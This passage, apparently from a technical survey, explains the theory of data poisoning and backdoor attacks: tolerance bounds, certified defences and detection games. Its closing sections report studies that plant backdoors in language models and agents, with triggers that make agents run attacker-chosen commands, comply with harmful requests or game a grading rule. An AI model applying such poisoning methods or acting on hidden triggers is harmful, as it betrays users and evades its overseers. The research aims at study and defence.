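Any learner that resists the attack has to give up some clean accuracy. It must sometimes ignore a short arc of unusual labels because an attacker may have produced them, and if the labels are genuine, the learner is wrong about that arc even without an attack. The proof by Gao and colleagues implies that a learner whose targeted error stays below 50% on all these problems must have a clean error of at least about η/6 on one of them. With 0.1% poison, this lower bound is less than 0.02%. A user could easily accept an error this small, but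 PAC learning requires the error to fall below every positive level as the data grows.

#### Why the VC dimension matters

The factor d arises because the attacker can use every allowed change on one part of the problem. Suppose there are ten rare inputs with unrelated labels, each with a probability of 0.05%, and one common input with the remaining 99.5%. In 100,000 training examples, each rare input appears about 50 times. With η = 0.1%, the attacker can change 100 examples, which is enough to relabel every copy of any one rare input.

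If the test input is rare, a targeted attacker relabels all its copies, and the other examples contain no information about the correct label, so the learner is wrong at least half the time. The rare inputs have a combined probability of 0.5%, so the targeted error is at least about 0.25%. An untargeted attacker has to divide the same 100 changes among all ten inputs. The targeted error grows in proportion to the number of rare inputs, while the limit on untargeted attacks stays at 2η.

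Hanneke and colleagues proved a lower bound of this form for every non-trivial class, and it holds even if the attacker does not know the learner's random bits. The best possible targeted error is therefore on the order of dη, though the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For linear classifiers, they also found a learner that always returns a linear classifier, with a weaker guarantee, on the order of d³η.

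#### When the input distribution is known

These limits concern learners that must work on every distribution. The two circles are a hard case because a small tilt of the plane changes the label of any chosen input while affecting few others. Gao and colleagues proved that the ordinary fewest-errors learner does much better if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. With enough data, its targeted error is at most about 5η√d, which is 5% for d = 100 and η = 0.1%.

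This learner's clean error still tends to zero as the training set grows, so it tolerates poisoning without giving up clean accuracy. The dependence on √d is unavoidable for accurate learners that return a linear classifier. An attacker who flips 20/√d of the labels can raise these learners' targeted error to about 99%, though this share is below 100% only in more than 400 dimensions.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

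In the agnostic setting, poisoning is a problem even for a class with two hypotheses. Suppose all the data concerns one email, and each reader independently judges it to be spam with probability p. The learner sees m of these judgements and has to predict the next one. The attacker knows the next judgement and may change a share η of the m that the learner sees. Hanneke and colleagues introduced this problem as a game with a coin of unknown bias.

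If p is 1/2, no prediction can be right more than half the time, even without an attack. With 10,000 judgements, the number of 1s averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so an attacker who can change 200 labels, or 2% of the data, can almost always make the majority wrong. This raises the majority learner's error from 50% to more than 99.9%. With a million judgements, changing 2,000 labels, or 0.2%, has the same effect.

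A different deterministic learner has the same weakness at some value of p. A sensible learner predicts 0 when all the judgements are 0 and 1 when they are all 1. As p rises from 0 to 1, the probability that it predicts 1 therefore changes continuously from 0 to 1, so it must equal 1/2 at some p. At that p, a random training set is equally likely to lead to either prediction. By a theorem about random samples, nearly every training set is then within about √(m ln m) changes of one that leads to the wrong prediction. An attacker who can make that many changes can therefore drive the learner's error towards 1.

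Deterministic learners can still be useful in the agnostic setting. In the coin problem, the best hypothesis has an error of up to 50%, and the attack doubles it. Hanneke and colleagues also found a deterministic learner whose targeted error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest error in the class, plus a term on the order of dη. This guarantee may be useful if, for example, the best spam filter in the class misclassifies 1% of mail. The best constant is unknown, but their lower bound shows it is at least 2.

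#### The poisoned coin with a randomised learner

A randomised learner can avoid the factor of two. Chornomaz and colleagues describe a simple one for the coin problem that draws a random sample of about 1/η judgements and predicts the sample's majority label. If η is 1%, the sample contains about 100 judgements, of which one is poisoned on average. Changing one label affects the majority only if the sample is almost tied, which happens about 8% of the time when p = 1/2. The excess error is therefore on the order of √η, or 10% here, whatever the size of the full training set.

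To see why no learner can do much better, let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after training on clean data with bias p. A learner that does well without an attack must predict mostly 0 when p is clearly below 1/2 and mostly 1 when it is clearly above. For η = 1%, Chornomaz and colleagues consider the range from p = 0.4 to p = 0.6, which extends √η = 0.1 on each side of 1/2. Suppose F rises from 0 to 1 over this range. If we divide the range into ten steps of width 0.02, F must rise by at least 0.1 in one of them.

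The attacker chooses a p in the middle of that step. By changing 1% of the labels, the attacker can make the data look as if it came from either end. If the next judgement is 1, the attacker moves the data to the lower end, where the learner is less likely to predict 1, and if it is 0, to the upper end. For p near 1/2, this makes the learner wrong about 55% of the time, an excess of 5 percentage points. A learner whose predictions change more gradually would be harder to attack but would make more mistakes on clean data.

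With d coins, each appears in about m/d of the training examples. An attacker who knows which coin matters can use the whole budget on that coin's examples and change a share dη of their labels. The excess error is then on the order of √(dη). The proof only works if the learner cannot infer one coin's bias from the others, so the biases are drawn independently at random.

Chornomaz and colleagues' own randomised learner matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. For a finite class with k hypotheses, the learner selects each hypothesis with a probability proportional to e^(−λ × training loss), a method from differential privacy. An attacker with a share η of the data can change each training loss by at most η, so each hypothesis becomes at most e^(2λη) times as likely. The average training loss is within (ln k)/λ of the lowest, so a larger λ favours accurate hypotheses, but it also makes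 the selection easier to influence. Setting λ = √((ln k)/η) balances the two effects, making both on the order of √(η ln k). For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random part of the data to choose a finite list of hypotheses that approximates the class. The guarantee also holds under public randomness, through the conversion described earlier.

#### What the rates mean in practice

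With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the realizable rate dη is 1% and the agnostic rate √(dη) is 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the targeted error in the realizable case requires cutting the share of poisoned data in half, while halving the excess error in the agnostic case requires cutting it to a quarter. Chornomaz and colleagues also showed that for every learner there is a single distribution on which an excess error on the order of √(dη) recurs at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

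The constants are too large for these rates to serve as numerical guarantees. The proved agnostic bound is 36√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), which is about 20 in this example, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. For d = 10, the bound falls below 1 only when the attacker controls fewer than about four examples in ten million. The matching lower bound is √(dη)/36, or about 0.3% in this example. For a given learner and dataset, a certificate computed from actual votes is far more informative.

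### Attacks that change about √m examples

The attack on the deterministic coin learner is one of those described earlier, which turn any learner's small chance of failure into near certainty by replacing about √m examples. The basic argument shows only that a bad training set exists nearby, and finding it could take far too long. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack avoids this search by going through the training examples one at a time. To estimate how likely the learner is to fail, the attacker fills in the remaining examples at random and retrains many times. If a replacement noticeably raises that chance, the attacker makes it. The attack needs fresh examples from the distribution and a great deal of retraining, but it runs in polynomial time.

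A budget of √m is a vanishing share of the data, so Gao and colleagues' learner should tolerate it. This is consistent with the attack, which needs a test input on which the learner already has a fixed chance of failing. Hanneke and colleagues point out that work on these attacks shows how to raise the error on particular test inputs, say from 1% to 50%, but does not establish what share of the population is vulnerable.

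Two learners with the same average error can differ greatly in their vulnerability to this attack. Suppose one learner is always wrong on the same 5% of inputs and right on the rest, whichever clean training set it receives. The other is wrong on every input for a random 5% of training sets. Both have an average error of 5%. The attack amplifies an existing chance of error, so it can make the second learner fail on nearly every input, but it has nothing to amplify on the 95% of inputs that the first learner always gets right.

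Partition and vote makes a learner more like the first of these. Suppose that, in the earlier case with 100 million examples and a million models, each model has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a test input. About 100,000 models will then be wrong, with very little variation, and an attacker would need to turn another 400,000 to win the vote, so a budget of 10,000 changes is far too small. The attack still works on inputs where the vote is close, but these become rarer as the models become more accurate.

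### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The VC dimension describes the hardest problems in a class, so limits based on it may be much too pessimistic for an easy input. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a separate limit for each test input. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict the input's most likely label with some fixed probability, such as 90%. According to the conjecture, for that input, no learner trained on m examples can tolerate more than m/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If n is 100 and the training set has 50,000 examples, the limit is on the order of 500.

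More exactly, for any learner, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce the probability of the right label to at most 1/k, where k is the number of labels, with on the order of m/n insertions and removals on average. Partition and vote achieves tolerance of this order, because training on m/n parts of n examples each gives m/n models that are usually right, and the attacker has to change a fixed share of these models. The conjecture therefore implies that partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best defence.

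The rates for targeted poisoning follow the same pattern. In the realizable setting, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε clean examples. If the tolerable share of poison is about one over that number, then η is about ε/d, which gives an error of about dη. In the agnostic setting, reaching an excess error of ε takes about d/ε² examples, and the same step gives an excess error of about √(dη). This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the conjecture is about individual inputs, while the rates are for the worst distribution.

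#### A case with a proof

The paper proves the conjecture for several problems, including one in which the learner already knows which inputs belong together. Suppose there are k equally common groups of images and k labels, and the learner only has to find out which label goes with which group. It needs on the order of k clean examples, because with far fewer it will probably have seen no image from the target's group.

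The attacker picks one of the k labels at random and swaps it with the correct label throughout the training set. If the attacker picks the correct label, nothing changes. The swap affects at most about 2/k of the examples, so with ten groups and 50,000 training examples, the attacker has to relabel at most about 10,000. The result looks exactly like clean data from a problem in which the two groups have each other's labels. The learner's prediction changes accordingly, so the probability of the right label falls to 1/k. The number of clean examples needed grows in proportion to k, and the tolerable share of poison shrinks in proportion to 1/k, which is consistent with the conjecture.

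#### Learners that the conjecture excludes

A learner that ignores its data and always predicts "cat" needs no examples to classify a picture of a cat correctly. If the definition of n included such learners, the conjecture would be meaningless for that picture. The formal statement therefore considers only "plausible" learners. In the problem with k groups, a learner is plausible if swapping two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", throughout the training set also swaps its probabilities of predicting them.

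The right set of plausible learners depends on the problem, and the conjecture includes no general rule for choosing it. For a problem where every input has an unrelated label, the paper uses a different condition, on only the training examples with the same input as the test example. A real image dataset has no obvious symmetry of this kind, so it is harder to say exactly what the conjecture implies for such a dataset, or what would refute the conjecture.

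#### Better learners give larger certificates

The conjecture suggests that defenders should look for learners that need less data. The paper tested this by changing only the data augmentation used to train the individual models. Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of each image, such as shifted or recoloured ones, to help it learn from few examples. The change doubled the certified robustness of partition and vote on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German traffic signs, without lowering accuracy. These certificates are valid whether or not the conjecture is true.

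If the conjecture holds, a defence that beats partition and vote by more than a constant factor must also contain a way to learn from less data. The paper examined defences based on nearest neighbours, which had appeared much more robust than partition and vote. It derived a data-efficient learner from them, and partition and vote achieved similar robustness when its individual models used that learner.

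## Definitions for backdoor attacks

A backdoor has no effect without its trigger, so a low loss on clean test data is no evidence that the model is safe. Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. Without poisoning, their classifier labelled 93.35% of clean test images correctly and gave the attacker's label to 10% of images with a small patch, which is the share that belongs to that category anyway. After they poisoned 0.01% of the training images with the patch, accuracy on clean images was still 93.35%, but the classifier gave the attacker's label to 97.57% of patched images.

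The average losses discussed so far don't measure this, because patched images practically never occur in the distribution D. A definition that counts them has to take the worst case over changes to the test input as well as the training data.

### Adding the trigger to the worst case

Let V(x) contain x itself and every altered version of x that the attacker could submit at test time, such as x with a patch in any corner. The targeted poisoning loss then becomes

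backdoor loss = sup over S' in A_b(S) and x' in V(x) of loss(f_r(S', x'), y).

The label y stays the same, since a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. If V(x) contains only x, the backdoor loss is the targeted poisoning loss. If the budget b is 0, it is the worst loss an attacker can cause by altering the input to a cleanly trained model. Robustness, defined from this loss as before, is 0 for an input if a sticker makes even the clean model misclassify it.

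Sosnin, Müller and colleagues use an average version of this definition. For each poisoned set, they calculate the share of test examples for which some x' in V(x) produces an output outside the safe set. The worst case is the largest share over all poisoned sets. The attacker must use the same poisoned set for all test examples but can vary the trigger between them, whereas many real backdoors use a single trigger. The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the model's accuracy on clean data. Both freedoms make the attacker stronger, so a bound on the worst-case share also covers ordinary backdoors. Sosnin and colleagues compute this bound from bounds on the model's scores over all inputs in V(x) and all parameter values in the intervals described earlier.

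*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) requires the prediction to stay the same for every training set within distance R of S and every test input within distance ρ of x, whether or not that prediction is correct. One of its certificates applies to a classifier that outputs the label most likely to result from picking a model at random from a partition-and-vote ensemble and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the test input.

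Suppose there are 100 models and two labels, and the winning label has a probability of 95%. Ten inserted examples can spoil at most ten models. In the worst case, all ten had predicted the winning label, which leaves it with 85 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or 94.4%. The trigger must reduce that share to 55.6% to bring the winning label's total probability down to 50%, which requires a trigger length of at least 1.45σ, compared with 1.64σ without poison.

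### The same input with and without poisoned training

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, ask only whether the poison changes the prediction on the triggered input. Let Ω be the trigger, S_Ω the training set with trigger patterns in some of its inputs, and S_0 the same set with those patterns removed. They call a classifier provably robust if

f(S_Ω, x + Ω) = f(S_0, x + Ω)

whenever the patterns in the training data are small enough. Both models receive the same triggered input, so the attacker gains nothing from having put the patterns into the training data.

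A learner can meet this condition and still have a high backdoor loss. If the trigger covers a whole stop sign, no model can recognise the sign, with or without poison. The difference between the two definitions also helps explain a disagreement about partition and vote. Sosnin and colleagues write that partitioning methods cannot reason about backdoors. A vote gives no bound on the loss over V(x), but voting certificates do guarantee that the poison cannot change the prediction on a triggered input.

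To obtain a certificate, Weber and colleagues add Gaussian noise to all the training inputs, train many models on differently noisy copies, and let them vote. Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B. The prediction is safe if

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_r‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where δᵢ is the pattern in the i-th of r poisoned examples, ‖δᵢ‖ is its length, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 1, so that the noise is as large as the whole pixel range, the certificate covers one pixel changed from black to white in one training image. It doesn't cover the same change in two images, because √2 is about 1.41.

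The comparison set S_0 also keeps the attacker's labels, so the guarantee removes the effect of the patterns but not of wrong labels. Weber and colleagues say that an attacker who only flips labels may still succeed.

#### What to assume about the trigger

Every guarantee above limits the size of what the attacker adds. Weber and colleagues limit the patterns in the training data, and the others limit the change to the test input. Without a limit, V(x) would contain genuine images of other categories, and no useful classifier could pass. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, object that smoothing only works for very small triggers, which the added noise can obscure. A distance can also be the wrong kind of limit for triggers that slightly warp the whole image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*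 (2026) points out that it may be impossible to specify a distance that makes such a change small.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines the "memorization capacity" of a hypothesis class as the number of sets of inputs, irrelevant to the ordinary task, that the class can memorise while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. Some backdoor attack can succeed if and only if this capacity is above zero for the sets of inputs that the attacker's patches can produce.

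### Recognising a trigger at run time

A defender might hope to find a backdoor by inspecting the model. However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect from the parameters, however much computing time it has. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore give the defender a particular input as well and ask whether it is a trigger. Their attacker may alter the model in any way, with or without poisoned data. For a given class of functions, the game has five steps:

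1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from the class.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*.
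5. The defender, who can read the full description of the function and sample inputs from D, accepts or rejects. The right answer is to accept f and reject f*.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if one strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

Defence is possible only because the attacker does not choose the trigger. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one of many inputs and 0 on the rest. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by choosing an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then receive a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess. In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f before seeing x*, so f almost always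 outputs 0 on x* and f* has to output 1 there. The defender can therefore win by rejecting any input on which the function outputs 1.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training but not afterwards. They regard the random trigger as the flaw in this analogy, because nothing similar restricts when such a system would stop cooperating.

#### The VC dimension again

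With unlimited computing time, the defender's best confidence is 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, or 1/2 if that is higher, where d is the VC dimension. The confidence approaches 1 only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The strategy adapts the voting method of Hanneke and colleagues. The defender evaluates the received function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses only the resulting labels to predict the label of the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times and rejects if most predictions disagree with the function's own output. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which f and f* differ, so most samples contain only labels that f would also give. With enough repetitions, the proof gives a confidence of at least about 1 − 15dε, which is 98.5% for d = 10 and ε = 0.01%.

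To see why d matters, let D be uniform over d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and let f label them at random. The attacker changes only the label of x*, so ε is 1/d. The pair (f*, x*) is then indistinguishable from a random labelling paired with a random input, so the defender can only guess.

#### Efficient learning and efficient defence

The prediction method in this strategy takes exponential time, but a polynomial-time PAC learner can replace it, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues proved that the converse fails if programs can consult a shared random function. No efficient algorithm can learn their class of random functions, but any two functions in it differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose.

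That makes defence trivial, so there is also a version in which the attacker always has a valid choice. Each function may treat one input as an exception, and its description specifies that input. The defender only has to check whether the suspect input is the exception. Nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

For small decision trees on uniformly distributed strings of bits, defence is faster than learning. The defender counts the bits the tree tests before it reaches a label, and rejects if there are too many. If f tests j bits of x* and f* tests k, the two trees disagree on at least a share 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. When ε is 2^−40, either j or k must therefore be at least 20. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has a chance of less than 0.1% of needing 20 tests, so the long path nearly always belongs to f*.

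Under certain cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker can scramble f* so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when it can inspect the whole circuit. A defender with unlimited time would still win against this attack, because f* differs from f on only one of 2^n inputs.

#### Detection without a loss

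The game contains no correct label, so a win implies nothing about loss. The original function f may be wrong on half of all inputs, and the defender must reject even when f* corrects one of f's mistakes. The parameter ε limits how much the function changes rather than how many training examples the attacker can alter, and one altered example may change a function on many inputs. The confidence is an average over random triggers, so a particular trigger might always escape detection. Drawing a conclusion about loss from detection requires assuming that f was right about x* and that the system withholds every output the defender rejects.

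### When an attack counts as detectable

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) defines detectability with a game for a fixed attack procedure. The defender trains one model on data that includes m poisoned examples and another on the same amount of clean data. A coin toss selects one of the two models, and a detector uses a few trusted examples to classify it as poisoned or clean. The detector's score is its probability of being correct, so 50% is no better than guessing.

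A companion game runs the whole defence, from filtering the data to repairing the trained model, and then measures clean accuracy and how often the trigger works. Lukas and Kerschbaum call this the robustness game, referring to the attack's robustness against repair, not the learner's robustness. The defender's score is the expected value of clean accuracy minus the trigger's success rate. A repaired model with 93% clean accuracy, on which the trigger works 5% of the time, scores 0.88.

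The attacker has to do well in both games with the same amount of poison. More poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and Kerschbaum used trusted data equal to 1% of the training set to repair every backdoored model they surveyed, and the repaired models lost at most 2% accuracy. However, each score applies to only one attack procedure.

#### A proof that effective attacks are detectable

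Esfandiari and colleagues instead make a statement about every attack that is effective in a sense they define. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and alters the inputs and labels of selected training examples. Both the selection and the rules for altering the examples may be random. The definition does not cover attackers who add examples.

The test uses conformal prediction, which scores how unusual an example is. Each possible label of an input gets a p-value, the share of examples at least as unusual as the input with that label. Labels with a p-value above ε form the prediction set. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, this set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. Esfandiari and colleagues compute one prediction set from data known to be clean and another from the suspect data, and raise an alarm if the two sets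 have no label in common.

An attack is effective at level r on an input if the p-values for the triggered input meet two conditions:

- With clean data, the attacker's label has a p-value below r and below that of the correct label.
- With poisoned data, the attacker's label has a p-value above r, and no other label does.

At ε = r, the poisoned data then give a prediction set with only the attacker's label, while the set from clean data excludes it. The sets are disjoint and the alarm goes off. The definition of effectiveness therefore does most of the work in the proof. The rest is a bound on false alarms. For two independent clean datasets, both sets contain the correct label with a probability of at least (1 − ε)², so at ε = 0.05 a false alarm has a probability of at most 9.75%. (In the experiments, the two datasets shared most of their images, so they were not independent. Adding the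 two error probabilities still gives a bound of 10% for exchangeable data.)

The strength of this guarantee depends on r. Suppose the correct label has a p-value of 0.9 under the clean data and 0.5 under the poisoned data, while the attacker's label has 0.3 and 0.6. The poisoning makes the attacker's label the most plausible one, but at ε = 0.05 both prediction sets contain both labels, so there is no alarm. This attack is effective at r = 0.5, but at ε = 0.5 the bound on false alarms is 75%. In general, the paper claims only detection in polynomial time "with probability better than pure guessing".

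In practice the test did much better than that against strong attacks. With 0.01% poison on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.05, it missed 6.4% of patched images and raised no false alarms on 500 clean ones. With 0.002% poison, the trigger still worked on 69% of patched images, and the test missed 48%.

#### An impossibility result

Pichler and colleagues proved a seemingly opposite result. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector designed without knowledge of the attack does no better than guessing for some combination of clean distribution and backdoor. This holds even if the detector is given the training data and the clean distribution.

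For example, an attacker could draw the poisoned examples from a secret thousandth of all possible clean examples. Each one looks ordinary, and a defender could detect the attack only by noticing an unusual number of repeats. Repeats become likely only when the number of training examples approaches the square root of the number of possible ones. For CIFAR-10, Pichler and colleagues calculate that detection with a 10% error rate would take at least 10^3697 training examples.

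The two theorems are compatible because they concern different attacks. Pichler and colleagues require only that the poisoned examples come from a sufficiently different distribution, even if they change no prediction. Esfandiari and colleagues count only attacks that shift particular p-values. But harmful attacks can evade detectors too. In a toy problem, Pichler and colleagues poisoned about half of 150 examples and moved the classifier's boundary without changing the distribution of the one statistic the detector checked.

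### One triggering input under each definition

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 1,000, all equally likely and all with the correct label 0. The learner memorises its training labels and predicts 0 for inputs it has not seen. Its training set includes 690 but not 700. The attacker adds a trigger of 10 to the example at 690 and changes its label, which turns (690, 0) into (700, 1). The model function now predicts 1 for 700 and 0 for everything else.

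| Definition | Result | Does it count as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Average clean error, τ = 1% | 0.1% | No |
| Sosnin and colleagues, triggers of up to 10, τ = 1% | 2.1%, because 21 inputs can become 700 | Yes |
| *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks*, one replacement and ρ = 10 | The prediction for 690 can change | Yes |
| Weber and colleagues | The prediction for 700 is 1 with the pattern in training and 0 without it | Yes |
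| Christiano and colleagues, functions with at most one input labelled 1 | The defender wins at least 99.9% of games | No |
| Lukas and Kerschbaum, detector that reads the whole function | Always right | No |
| Lukas and Kerschbaum, detector that tries 100 different random inputs | Right 55% of the time | Nearly |
| Esfandiari and colleagues, if the p-value of label 1 at 700 rises from 0.01 to 0.8 and that of label 0 falls from 0.9 to 0.02 | Effective at r = 0.05, and detected | Yes for the model, no for the detector |

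Some of these answers depend on details that don't affect the model function. If the training set had contained (700, 0) and the attacker had only changed its label, the function would be the same. But there would be no pattern to remove, so both of the models that Weber and colleagues compare would predict 1, and there would be no failure under their definition.

Under Christiano and colleagues' definition, the result depends on the class of functions. If the class contained all functions on the 1,000 inputs, its VC dimension would be 1,000. An attacker could start from random labels and change one, and the defender could only guess.

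Under Sosnin and colleagues' definition, the error depends on the assumed trigger. If the attacker can't alter test inputs, the error is 0.1%. If the attacker can move an input by any amount, the error is 100%, because the attacker can change every input to 700.

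## Whether the definitions fit large language models

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Post-training then adapts it using sample answers and people's preferences between pairs of answers. The learner is the whole sequence of stages, because a later stage can erase or preserve the effects of earlier poisoning. The definition of tolerance stays the same, but anyone who applies it has to decide what the budget counts, which loss measures the harm, and how much harm is too much.

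### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by the share of the data that the attacker controls. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. The intended backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

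The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but no attack succeeded with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest model.

Suppose a developer promises that training tolerates 0.001% of poisoned tokens. For the smallest model, 250 poisoned documents exceed that limit, so the attack doesn't contradict the promise. The same number falls within the limit for the largest model, so there the attack refutes the promise. If b poisoned documents are enough at every scale, the tolerated share of m training documents is below b/m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows, so no fixed share above zero can be safe at every scale.

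This is likely because the trigger phrase never appears in clean text, so more clean text adds nothing that contradicts the poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

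These results concern ordinary training, not every possible learner. Partition and vote can tolerate a number of changes that grows with the training set, and the Lethal Dose Conjecture allows for that too. The experiments give only an upper bound on tolerance. At a threshold of 50, the pretrained models tolerate at most 249 documents. The failed attacks with 100 documents don't prove that the models tolerate 100.

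The bound of 249 also applies only to a learner that stops after pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and in one of their experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that included poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

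When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poison and the trigger was one that can occur in ordinary requests, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5% of prompts. In a single training run with the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it did so on 1.4%. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training, so the figure of 250 does not apply to language models in general.

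### Average damage follows a different law

The share of poison may still be a useful budget when the concern is average quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the share η of poison in its pretraining data. In their training runs, the relative increase was roughly C·η^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time.

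A smooth theory would predict a = 2, because the loss is flat near the best parameters for clean data, so moving the parameters by an amount proportional to η raises the loss in proportion to η². To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues solved a regression model in which a few clean examples are extremely large. The chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner caps the influence of each example at a level c. A higher cap keeps more of the information in large clean examples but gives poison more influence.

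The damage under the best cap depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter:

- With scarce data, meaning a fixed number of examples per parameter, a single poisoned example can outweigh the clean ones. Leaving out constants, the damage is c^(−q) + ηc². The cap that balances the two terms gives damage proportional to η^(q/(q+2)).
- With ample data, meaning that the number of examples per parameter grows without limit before η shrinks, clean examples dilute the poison everywhere. The damage is (c^(−(q−1)) + ηc)², and the best cap gives η^(2−2/q).

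For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so dividing the share of poison by four halves the damage when data is scarce and divides it by four when data is ample. A developer who relies on an exponent measured in one regime can therefore misjudge the damage in the other.

Neither law guarantees tolerance to every attacker. The regression model assumes one kind of poison, and Halder and colleagues connect it to language models only through hypotheses left for future work. Both laws also describe average quality, not backdoors. If 0.00016% of the training data is poisoned, a law with a = 1 and C = 1 would predict that perplexity on clean text rises by 0.00016%, even though a backdoor can work at that share.

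### When clean data strengthens the poison

Whether poison works at all can depend on the rest of the training data, which neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples describes. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contain no German, and every request for them mentions a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had produced without the instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on this mixture answered 72% of prompts from Michael in German, and still answered everyone else in English.

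Longer training does not explain the change, since training on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took produced no German. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the training set at 30,000 examples, 0% of answers were in German with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poison, and 0% when all of them were.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave it unclear whether German goes with Michael or with the task of continuing a list. Regularisation, which keeps the trained model close to the original, favours the task. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't involve that task, so the model answers in English. The clean lists show the same task without any influence of the German instruction, which leaves Michael as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues put this into a regression formula for the fraction of the behaviour that appears on prompts with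 the trigger:

fraction = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and c describe the strength of regularisation. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. With only 100 poisoned examples, it stays near 6% however much clean data there is. Similarly, the model in the experiment needed about 500 poisoned lists. The formula does not explain why a large amount of poison worked without clean data in some tests.

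The effect extends beyond harmless habits such as answering in German. In another test, the poison consisted of answers that game a grading rule, each paired with a prompt asking for such an answer. After training on 970 of these examples, the model gave misaligned responses to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples replaced four fifths of the poison, the rate was 15.7%. These experiments all used small language models, and nobody has yet tested the effect in pretraining.

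The worst-case definition of tolerance remains valid given these results, because an attacker who may replace all 30,000 examples can still choose to replace only 30% of them. But robustness depends on the clean set S, and adding clean data to S can reduce robustness. A certificate for one training set therefore doesn't guarantee robustness for a larger set that contains it.

A batch of data that does no harm when a model trains on it alone may do harm in a mixture, so a developer who finds that a dataset is safe at 100% poison cannot conclude that it's safe at 30%. Adding clean data can help, but it isn't a dependable defence. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened the poison, but it made little difference in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

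### What counts as harm in generated text

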